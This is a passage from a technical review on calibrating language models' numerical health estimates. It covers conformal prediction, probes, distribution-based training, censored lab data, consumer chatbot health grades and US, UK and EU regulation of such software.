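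Only ten scores are zero or below, so the stated 90% ranges had coverage of 50%. For a 90% target, k is 21 × 0.9, or 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The 19th score is 13, so every range becomes 13 wider at each end. Here is what happens to a new patient with a stated range of 104 to 122:

| Target coverage | Place of the score used | Added at each end | Corrected range | Fewest calibration patients possible |
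|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17th | 8 | 96 to 130 | 4 |
| 90% | 19th | 13 | 91 to 135 | 9 |
| 95% | 20th | 21 | 83 to 143 | 19 |
| 99% | 21st, which does not exist | No finite amount | Unlimited | 99 |

A new patient's score would be no higher than the 18th of the 20 scores only 18 times in 21, or 86% of the time. The 18th score therefore misses the 90% target, even though 18 is 90% of 20.

The minimum numbers in the last column follow from the requirement that k be no larger than n:

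(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1

The method needs at least 9 patients for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, it can guarantee only an unlimited range. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration cases for each group of questions, but that is too few for their 95% intervals, because the method would need the 16th-smallest score and there are only 15.

Having just over the minimum number of patients also has a drawback. With 20 patients and a 95% target, the worst forecast sets the width for everybody. If that forecast had missed by 50 instead of 21, the new patient's range would be 54 to 172.

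### The width of the corrected ranges

Epstein and colleagues fitted the correction on 500 questions, which was plenty even for 99% intervals. The correction brought coverage close to every requested level and improved the interval scores, most of all at 99%, where the average over three models fell from 293 to 119.

Hobor and colleagues used a different score because their statistics ranged from small percentages to values in the thousands. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval, so the correction multiplies the width instead of adding a fixed amount. The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5, and coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. By their formula, the corrected interval extends 2 to 5 times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original, although they describe it as 2 to 5 times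 as wide.

If a model estimates 18% and states an interval of 15% to 21%, a multiplier of 2 gives a corrected interval of 6% to 30%. A multiplier of 5 gives 0% to 48%, with the lower end set to zero because a percentage can't be negative here. The wider interval doesn't overstate the precision of the estimate, but a reader learns little more from it than that the condition affects fewer than half of people.

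Conformal prediction does not make the model's estimates more accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the model's measure of uncertainty is worthless, but the intervals are then too wide to be useful. A hospital should therefore check the corrected width before deciding whether to use a model. If next month's haemoglobin could be anywhere from 83 to 143, the forecast will rarely change what a doctor does.

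### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have collected. In practice, a hospital collects one set, fits the correction and uses it for many patients. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that the guarantee has little bearing on this use of a single set. A hospital would have to recalibrate repeatedly on new patients to get the 90% average.

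One demonstration of the problem used a model that classifies tissue in microscope images. With a coverage target of 90%, 19% of the calibration sets of 10 images led to coverage below 85%. None of the sets of 200 images did.

The likely size of the shortfall can be calculated in advance. For a given calibration set, long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. With 20 patients and a 90% target, the average coverage is 90.5%, but about 18% of calibration sets give less than 85%, and 7% give less than 80%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as

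α(1 − α)/(n + 2)

The standard deviation of coverage at the 90% level is about 6.4 percentage points with 20 calibration patients, 2.1 with 200 and 0.9 with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

The spread in coverage does not depend on the model or the disease. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) also derives the exact distribution of coverage for a limited batch of future patients, and uses it to give a rule for choosing the size of the calibration set. A hospital can therefore work out how many patients it needs before it collects any data, though for a rare disease it may need more than it will see in a decade.

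### Good coverage overall, poor coverage for some patients

Coverage of 90% overall can conceal a group of patients for whom the ranges often fail. If coverage is 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the remaining fifth, the total is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme case that the conformal guarantee still allows, in which the ranges always contain the true value for 90% of people and never do for the other 10%. No method can guarantee the right coverage for every possible kind of patient without further assumptions.

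Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, used data from 61,538 admissions to American hospitals to predict how long patients would stay. Their model was a conventional one that combines decision trees. With ordinary conformal prediction, the 95% intervals had 95.0% coverage overall. When the researchers sorted patients into fifths by how uncertain the prediction was, coverage was between 96.2% and 99.7% in the four less uncertain fifths but only 81.7% in the most uncertain fifth.

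This happened because every patient's interval had the same width, about 16 days, even though the median stay was 3 days. That is far too wide for a routine case and too narrow for a complicated one. Doctors probably most want a reliable range for patients whose course is hard to predict.

Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing each error by the patient's estimated uncertainty before sorting the scores. This gave narrower intervals to patients who were easier to predict and wider ones to patients who were harder to predict. Coverage in the hardest fifth rose to 90.9%, while overall coverage fell to 94.3%. The uncertainty estimates needed the conformal step because intervals built directly from them were less than a day wide and had only 14% coverage. A language model's stated range could be used in the same way as those estimates, provided it is wider for patients who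 are harder to predict.

Another solution is to calibrate each group separately. In the haemoglobin example, suppose the four highest scores (8, 10, 13 and 21) all belong to patients on chemotherapy. For a 90% target, the other 16 patients need the highest of their own scores, which is 7. Their ranges are then widened by 7 at each end instead of 13, because the less predictable chemotherapy patients no longer affect them. But a 90% range needs at least nine patients, and only four are on chemotherapy. The hospital could guarantee those four at most 80%, and only by adding 21 at each end.

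The number of patients required grows quickly with the number of groups. Three age bands, two sexes and five diagnoses make 30 groups. Intervals at the 95% level require at least 19 patients per group, so the hospital needs at least 570 patients with known outcomes. At 200 per group, it needs 6,000. It also has to choose the groups in advance, and coverage can still be poor in a group it did not include.

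### When the patients or the model change

The proof requires that new patients resemble the calibration patients, so that a new patient's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. A correction fitted in an outpatient clinic may fail in intensive care. Even at one hospital, coverage may drift as treatments and referral patterns change.

The model also has to stay the same, but providers of commercial chatbots can replace the model behind a product without telling its users. Suppose a new version moves each end of its haemoglobin ranges inward by 5. Every score would rise by 5. The hospital, still adding 13, would produce ranges that contain the true value only for patients whose old score would have been 8 or less. Coverage would fall from 19 in 21 (90%) to 17 in 21 (81%), but the ranges on the screen would still be labelled "90%". The question-answering study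 with a fixed confidence threshold showed that changing the prompt can do similar damage.

A hospital can partly protect itself by using a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and by keeping the prompt unchanged. When either changes, it should run the old calibration patients through the new set-up and recalculate the scores. This takes little work because the patients' outcomes are already known, but those outcomes must not have been in the new model's training data.

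Old cases are less useful if the patient population changes. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions of the method that give more weight to recent calibration patients, or to those who resemble the new patients. But the more unequal the weights, the smaller the effective number of calibration patients, which causes the same problems as a small calibration set. The hospital also has to estimate how the population has changed, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

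Monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced. The hospital records each range, waits for the measured value and counts the misses, meaning values that fall outside their range. If coverage is 90%, 100 patients should produce about 10 misses. A hospital that investigates whenever it sees 16 or more would have a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect a fall in coverage to 80% about 87% of the time. With only 50 patients and an alarm at nine misses, the false-alarm rate is about 6% and the chance of detecting the same fall is 69%. If a group makes up a fifth of patients, the hospital would have to wait for 500 patients to get 100 from that group and monitor it as precisely as it monitors 100 patients overall.

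Calibrating and monitoring forecasts of blood counts takes little extra work because laboratories measure the counts anyway, but for meal photographs somebody has to weigh the food. A hospital cannot use conformal prediction for biological age, because biological age has no true values.

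## Intervals read from inside a model or learned in training

Conformal prediction widens a range after the model has stated it. Researchers with access to the model itself can also try to read a range from its internal calculations, or train the model so that the spread of its answers matches its errors. Only a range that has been checked against true values can serve as a prediction interval, and some of these methods never use them.

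### Probes that predict a model's answers

Measuring the spread of a model's answers normally requires asking it the same question many times. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether the spread can be read from the model's activations before it writes any digits. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. A *probe* is a small separate network that learns to predict something from these activations without changing the model.

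The researchers mainly used Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They gave it series of 3 to 40 numbers, generated from noisy mathematical curves, and collected 100 sampled answers for the next number in each series. The probe received 32,768 activations per series, from the model's last eight layers. It learned to predict the mean, the median and other quantiles of the 100 answers. (The 5% quantile is the value that 5% of the answers fall below.)

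The answers ranged from thousandths to thousands, which is hard for an ordinary network because an error of 10 is trivial at 10,000 but enormous at 1. The probe therefore predicts the power of ten separately from the value divided by that power. For a haemoglobin of 128 g/L, it would predict 10² and 1.28. Even on the data with the narrowest range, this split cut the mean squared error by 33% for the mean and 42% for the median, compared with an ordinary network.

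To learn a quantile, the probe minimises the *quantile loss*, also called the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and an answer y, it is

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the probe's estimate q of the 95% quantile of a model's carbohydrate answers is 70 g. An answer of 80 g then gives a quantile loss of 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, while an answer of 60 g gives 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. Raising q by 1 g reduces the loss by 0.95 for every answer above it and increases the loss by 0.05 for every answer below it. This lowers the total loss as long as more than 5% of the answers lie above q, so the total is smallest when q is the actual 95% quantile. The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses for an interval's two bounds, multiplied by 2/α.

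On series held out from training, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's answers, and its 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%. A probe estimate took 0.034 seconds, compared with 3.28 seconds for 100 sampled answers.

The intervals were less reliable on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 real time series from 31 public datasets, including air passenger numbers, sunspot counts and heart rates. The 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers when the probe had trained on the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to it, and 67.7% when it had trained only on the artificial curves.

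The intervals' bounds also had large errors, despite good average coverage. In the data where the model's typical answers lay between −1 and 1, the probe's median was off by 0.05 on average, but the bounds of its 95% interval were off by about 0.6. Some of this error comes from sampling, since the 2.5% quantile depends on only the two or three most extreme of the 100 answers. Still, some intervals were probably much too wide and others much too narrow.

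### Calibration to the answers and calibration to the truth

All the coverage figures above are shares of the model's own answers that fell inside the intervals. Neither the probe's training nor the coverage check used true values, so the intervals describe how much the model's answers vary from run to run. A probe could pass this check perfectly even if the model's answers were always wrong.

Here is an invented example in which a probe predicts 90% intervals for a model's haemoglobin forecasts, in g/L:

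| Patient | Probe's 90% interval | Model's own answers inside | Measured value | Measured value inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 to 126 | 91% | 121 | Yes |
| 2 | 104 to 110 | 89% | 97 | No |
| 3 | 131 to 137 | 90% | 124 | No |
| 4 | 95 to 105 | 92% | 99 | Yes |
| 5 | 110 to 116 | 88% | 103 | No |

The intervals contain 90% of the model's answers on average, so the probe is perfectly calibrated to the model. But they contain only two of the five measured values. Widening every interval by 7 g/L at each end would make them contain all five, but they would then also contain nearly all of the model's answers, and the probe would no longer be calibrated to the model. When a model's answers vary less than its errors, the intervals cannot match both the spread of its answers and the size of its errors.

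For the cheese sandwich, a perfect probe would have reproduced Claude's narrow interval, far from the true value.

Piskorz and colleagues compared point estimates with the true next values in their artificial series. The mean squared error was 0.0555 for the average of the model's answers and 0.0562 for the probe's estimate of that average. A Gaussian process, a conventional statistical method, scored 0.0717, and repeating the last value scored 0.1226. The model's answers were therefore centred quite well on this task, but that doesn't show whether their spread was right. The researchers report how many of the model's answers fell inside the intervals, but not how many of the true values did.

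Training on true values instead of sampled answers avoids this problem. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the part of the model that writes text with a part that outputs several quantiles. The new part minimises the same quantile loss, but y is now the true price of an item. A hospital could do the same with measured haemoglobin values, but it would need many patients with known results, which a probe of the model's answers does not require.

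### Rewarding the spread of a set of answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it answer and rewarding the better answers. If the reward for a number is simply its closeness to the truth, every answer to a question is pushed towards the same value, and the spread disappears. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward a whole set of answers instead. They use the CRPS, which for a set of sampled answers is

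CRPS = average distance from the answers to the true value − half the average distance between two answers

The second average runs over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. To divide the reward among the answers, the method removes one at a time and recalculates the score. An answer earns credit if the score gets worse without it. In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of all three is 0.89, and the credits work out as follows:

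| Answer | Squared error | CRPS without this answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

A reward based on squared error would favour 3 over 8. Here 8 earns more than three times as much credit as 3, because 8 is the only answer above the true value.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the running time and memory use of computer programs and three chemical properties of molecules. They built 90% intervals from the spread of its answers. Across the five datasets, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 42 for reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so a gap of 42 means that most of those intervals were far too narrow.

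However, the researchers had rescaled the spread of every method's answers before measuring coverage. The published figures for the three molecular datasets suggest that the unscaled answers were still much too close together:

| Property | Root mean squared error | Standard deviation of the model's answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 0.871 | 0.255 | 3.4 |
| Energy released or absorbed on dissolving | 2.360 | 0.311 | 7.6 |
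| Preference for fat over water | 0.776 | 0.128 | 6.1 |

If the spread matched the errors, the ratios would be close to 1. The spread was also too narrow for running times. The new reward raised the share of programs whose true value lay between the lowest and highest answers from 37.7% to 53.6%, but with 12 answers per program, as in the training, a well-calibrated model would reach 11/13, or 85%. The method therefore yields intervals only after a correction based on known values. Its main benefit may be that the spread is more closely related to the size of the error, which makes such a correction more effective.

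It also improved the point estimates. The rank correlation with true running times was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for ordinary fine-tuning, and errors fell on all three molecular datasets. However, a conventional model that uses the three-dimensional structure of molecules had smaller errors on all three.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a better CRPS only on the running-times dataset, at 0.307 compared with 0.339. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult programs and report that their method comes out slightly ahead if they exclude the worst 2%, though nobody could exclude the hardest cases in clinical use.

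### A better point estimate from RELISH

RELISH, by Su and Lease, also learns from true values but returns only a point estimate. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small network that keeps a running summary of the input. The network updates this summary in three steps, each time comparing it with the model's activations for every token, and then converts it into a number. These comparisons let the network pick out a few informative words that averaging the activations could blur.

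The added network has 3.4 to 3.7 million trainable parameters, at most 0.04% of the language model's size. RELISH had the smallest average error in Su and Lease's comparison, and it beat the next best method, fine-tuning with a penalty for numerical distance, when there were more than 512 training examples. With fewer than 256, the fine-tuning method did better, so a hospital with few patients would have no reason to prefer RELISH.

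Su and Lease mention that outputs trained with the quantile loss could replace the final calculation and give a range, but they did not test this. Conformal prediction could also put an interval around the existing estimate.

### Rounded results and detection limits

The methods described so far treat each training value as exact, but laboratory results often aren't. A result printed as 1.2 stands for anything from 1.15 to 1.25. A test also has a detection limit, below which the laboratory can report only a bound, such as "<5.0 mg/L" for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

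Developers usually exclude results reported only as below a limit, such as "<5.0", from the training data or replace them with a number. Excluding them removes the people with the lowest values, so the model will tend to overestimate values for similar people. Replacing every "<5.0" with 2.5, which nobody measured, teaches the model that exactly 2.5 is a very common result, and its intervals for healthy people may shrink around that number.

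Yan and colleagues train the model on the report as written, raising the total probability of all the values that fit it without favouring any one of them. This total is quick to compute because numbers of a fixed length that share their first digits form a range.

Suppose the model writes C-reactive protein in tenths with three digits, so that 049 means 4.9. The report "<5.0" fits every number from 000 to 049. All of them start with 0 and continue with a digit from 0 to 4, and the last digit can be anything:

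P(below 5.0) = P(first digit is 0) × P(second digit is 0 to 4, given that the first is 0)

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, multiplying them gives a total of 0.4. The calculation covers 50 possible values without listing them. For any range, it needs only the digit probabilities along the lower and upper ends. Each training step took almost the same time with a million possible values as with a hundred.

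Yan and colleagues first used artificial data for which they knew the true distribution. They hid most of the exact values, leaving only rounded values or bounds, and measured the gap between the predicted and true distributions (lower is better, in thousandths):

| Share of training values that were exact | Sum over all values that fit | Inexact values left out | Inexact values replaced by a number |
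|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8 | Not possible | 34.1 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 5.2 | 12.3 |

The gap was 3.8 with only exact values. The new method therefore learned a reasonable distribution even without any exact values, and replacing inexact values was worse than discarding them.

The study also used 14,850 real laboratory measurements of how strongly chemical compounds block hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drug developers run this test because blocking the channel can disturb the heart's rhythm. About 30% of the training results were bounds, mostly because even the highest concentration tested did not block the channel enough to give an exact value.

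| Training method | Typical probability given to a bound in the test data | Typical factor by which the median missed an exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all values that fit | 44% | 4.5 |
| Bounds left out | 13% | 4.2 |
| Bounds replaced by a number | 26% | 4.4 |

The columns show values converted from the published average log scores and log errors. The new method was much better at predicting which compounds would have results beyond the measurable range, but its point estimates for exact results were slightly worse. The comparison on exact results may favour the model trained only on them. Even so, these data support using the method to get a better distribution, but not to get better point estimates.

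The trained model gives a full distribution, and software can compute any quantile from it without sampling. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. Yan and colleagues do not report the coverage of such intervals, so nobody knows whether they would contain 95% of true values.

The method also assumes that, for patients with the same recorded data, every value that fits a report was equally likely to produce it. The assumption would fail if a laboratory used a more sensitive test to recheck results just under 5.0. The remaining "<5.0" reports would then come mostly from people with much lower values.

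A patient who is still alive after 14 months provides only a lower bound on survival time. Yan and colleagues tested this kind of data using the running times of computer programs, and cut off 45% of those times in training. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) uses real clinical outcomes, but it trains the model by comparing patients with one another. Comparisons can teach a model which patients are likely to live longer without teaching it to give a range in months.

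### Access to the model and tests on patients

All four main methods require access to the inside of the model:

| Method | What it learns from | What it gives | Access needed | Coverage of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (Piskorz and colleagues) | The model's own answers | Interval for those answers | Read activations | Not reported |
| Rewards for sets of answers (Park and colleagues) | True values | Point estimate, and an interval after rescaling | Change weights | Within 3 points of 90% on average, after rescaling |
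| RELISH (Su and Lease) | True values | Point estimate | Read activations | No interval |
| Sum over values that fit (Yan and colleagues) | Exact, rounded and bounded values | Full distribution | Train added weights and read token probabilities | Not reported |

Someone who uses a commercial chatbot can't apply any of these methods, because the provider keeps the weights and activations private. A hospital could apply them to an open model it runs itself, such as the one behind Genie Digital Twin. A probe or a RELISH network works only with the model it was trained on, so a hospital that replaces the model has to train the probe or network again.

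None of the four studies tested its method on patients' records. The hERG measurements come closest to hospital laboratory data, but they describe compounds, and the probe study used heart rates only to check the probe against the model's answers. A first clinical test could use blood counts from existing records. Researchers would train the quantiles on measured values from one group of patients, correct them with conformal prediction on a second, and count how often the intervals miss the measured values in a third.

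## Health estimates that chatbots give to the public

Someone who asks a chatbot about their own health usually gets one uncorrected number or grade and has nothing to check it against, whereas a hospital can check a language model's estimates against its patients' outcomes and correct them. In January 2026 OpenAI opened a waiting list for ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can read a user's fitness data and medical records. OpenAI announced its release to US users that July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), and it reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026).

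### A reporter's heart grade

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried the version of ChatGPT that had a waiting list and described the results in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. When he connected ten years of data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for "simple scores for heart health and longevity", ChatGPT gave him an F.

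When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a blunt reading of device data and offered a more useful score if he added his medical records. He added them and asked for a grade from A to F for his cardiovascular health over the decade, and this time he got a D. When he repeated the question several times, the grade varied between F and B. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age and gender, or left out recent blood tests that it had access to. Anthropic's Claude, given the same kind of data, graded him between C and B−.

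Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that an insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless" and the variation "totally unacceptable". ChatGPT had relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it takes a treadmill and a mask, so a watch can only estimate it, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler also noticed that his resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, but ChatGPT treated the readings as a clear signal about his health.

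OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh the data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and said it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. Both companies said the products are not meant for clinical assessment.

This was one person's test of an early version, and Fowler does not say how many times he asked. He had added data and reworded the question before the grade changed from F to D, so that change is not run-to-run variation. The later swings between F and B are better evidence of such variation. If the letters follow the usual American school percentages, an F is below 60 and a B starts at 80, so the score moved by more than 20 points. Other users may have had better results. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives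 of ChatGPT Health* contrasts his test with the "wildly differing" experience of a US health official whose daughter has a rare disease.

### Why the grade looks dependable

If a watch underestimates VO2 max by 13%, ten years of its estimates will be about as biased as one year's. A user might still expect an answer based on six million heartbeats to be precise because the sample is so large.

Fowler's prompt did not define the grades, and it is unclear from his account whether an F meant a high risk of a heart attack, poor fitness for his age or a decline over the decade. The missing definition is easy to overlook because Americans know that an F is a fail. A biological age given without a comparison group has the same weakness.

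Connecting medical records probably makes a chatbot's assessment seem more thorough, although ChatGPT did not always use Fowler's records. Both chatbots also declined to estimate the age at which he might die, which a user could easily take as a sign that the companies had checked the answers their chatbots do give.

Finally, the chatbot gave the grade without a range. A user who asked only once would have seen an F or a B, with no indication that the other was possible.

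### Experiments on showing uncertainty

An obvious remedy is to show users how uncertain the answer is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 Americans who had university degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a response that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and could follow its links or search the web before deciding. Four of the responses were wrong.

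The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups. One saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score, stated by the model, for the whole response. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the last saw words shaded by token probability.

| Uncertainty shown | Correct final answers | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
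| None | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| One score for the response | 62% | 66% | 55% |
| A score for each step | 65% | 67% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 65% | 73% | 57% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them search the web less, for 25% of the questions compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information. Scores for the response or its steps also made people less confident in their own answers.

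A display that reliably marked the wrong responses could have brought accuracy close to 100%. The researchers deliberately kept typical confidence scores, including overconfident ones, so their results are stronger evidence against today's confidence displays than against displays with accurate scores. Each group gave only 384 answers, so chance could hide a real difference of about 6 percentage points.

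Better-calibrated information seems to help somewhat. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people shown calibrated frequencies matched their reliance on the AI more closely to its confidence. Participants still switched to incorrect suggestions under all four ways of presenting uncertainty.

Even an accurate warning that an AI is unsure is of little use to someone with no better way to decide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which users struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about, so their decisions did not improve. It also cites a finding that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers overall without making them more accurate.

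All these studies concern confidence in an answer, whereas a health estimate needs a numerical range. The closest test of ranges is *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study in which gig drivers used a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected ranges to lower trust and reliance, but the results only partly supported this. The effects varied by display.

There is no good evidence yet that showing a range improves people's decisions about their health, though it could help in some cases. Suppose a chatbot puts someone's ten-year risk of a heart attack at 8%, and doctors would offer treatment at 10%. A range of 7% to 9% supports not starting treatment, while a range of 3% to 20% is too wide to settle the question, so the person should get a proper assessment. The range helps only if it has the stated coverage and the person can get that assessment.

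It is also unclear whether clinicians would use ranges better. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warns in *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* that users may check a consistently accurate system less over time, so human oversight may not remain an adequate safeguard.

### What a home glucose meter has to prove

A home glucose meter also shows a single number without a range, but people can reasonably dose insulin from it because the manufacturer has to test its errors first. The 2013 edition of the international standard ISO 15197 requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% when it is 100 or higher. If the laboratory value is 200, for example, the reading should be between 170 and 230. The standard also requires 99% of readings to fall in the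 zones of an error chart where a mistake would have little or no effect on the patient's outcome.

This standard limits the errors of individual readings, so a meter with a good average can still fail. Suppose a meter's readings were 13% too low on average, like the watch's estimates of VO2 max, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About a third of the readings would be more than 15% too low, and the meter would fail.

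Developers could test carbohydrate estimates in the same way, using weighed meals. Claude estimated 28 g of carbohydrate for the cheese sandwich that contained 40 g, which was 30% too low and twice the error that the standard allows for most glucose readings. No laboratory can measure the correct letter grade for a heart, so a developer could only test whether the grade stays the same when someone repeats the question, and whether people with worse grades later have more heart attacks.

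### When an estimate counts as a medical device in the United States

US law requires evidence for some health software and not for other software, depending mainly on what the maker intends it for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA (2026) explains the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a non-binding guidance document. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

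1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently.

Software that gives recommendations to patients does not meet the third condition. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrate intake and blood glucose. The agency also treats any image as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a meal photograph used for dosing would probably count.

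How the FDA regulates doctors' software depends heavily on urgency. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules on a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. It was stricter before 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency has deleted a 2022 statement that a risk score for a specific disease does not meet the third condition.

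A separate exclusion covers software that supports a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA explains how it applies this exclusion and when it will leave other low-risk wellness products alone. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) lists the conditions for wearables that estimate quantities such as blood pressure, including that they must not guide specific clinical action and that any values resembling clinical ones need validation. According to *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the law firm Covington, a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show the effects of food can qualify only if the maker warns people with diabetes against using it.

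The Congressional Research Service notes that this guidance does not specifically address AI products. A letter grade does not resemble any clinical value, so the validation condition might not apply to it, even though a grade is harder to validate than a blood pressure reading.

Here is how the US rules probably apply to the main uses of language models discussed so far:

| Use | Probable status | Reason |
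|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate from a photograph, sold for insulin dosing | Device | Advises patients on treatment |
| The same estimate, sold for general nutrition | Not a device | Healthy-lifestyle use |
| Risk of death or ischaemia, to guide urgent care after a brain haemorrhage | Device | Urgent decision |
| Long-term risk of death, for a doctor's planning | Device rules probably not enforced | Resembles the transplant example |
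| Forecast of a blood count, for a doctor | Unclear | Depends on the use and on whether the doctor can review its basis |
| Biological age, sold to the public as lifestyle information | Probably not a device | No claim about disease |
| Heart grade from a chatbot | Disputed | Sold as information, but users may treat it as a diagnosis |

The same carbohydrate estimate, with the same error, can therefore fall inside or outside the rules depending on how the maker presents it. A general chatbot marketed without medical claims may fall outside them even if people use its answers to dose insulin. Lawyers disagree about how much the maker's presentation should matter. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to escape regulation.

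The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI, which includes chatbots. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no rules. In it, the agency suggests judging risk by how strongly a product directs its users and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Such changes are a problem for any correction fitted to an earlier version. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA did not say which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments.

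### The British and European position

British rules also depend on the intended purpose. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA wrote that general-purpose language models are unlikely to count as medical devices if their developers make no medical claims, but that models developers build, adapt or market for medical purposes are likely to count. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software and lists prediction and prognosis of disease among the medical purposes, so an app sold to estimate a patient's risk of death would normally be a device under it.

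These rules can delay a product. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported in January that OpenAI would not offer ChatGPT Health in the UK or the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures.

### Disclaimers and the developers' case

OpenAI and Anthropic say that their chatbots can't replace a doctor. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes ChatGPT Health's disclaimer that the product is "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The companies present the products as a way to prepare for an appointment or get advice on exercise. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million users ask health and wellness questions every week. The companies can also argue that people will ask anyway, and that many of these users have no better source.

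The disclaimer is a weak safeguard. Many participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues already knew that AI makes mistakes, and they had links and a search panel next to every response. Yet the group without uncertainty information accepted about half of the wrong answers. A disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it can't help users distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. The DTN-UK statement's advice to check a carbohydrate estimate against real-world data, such as a food label, is more useful because users can act on it.

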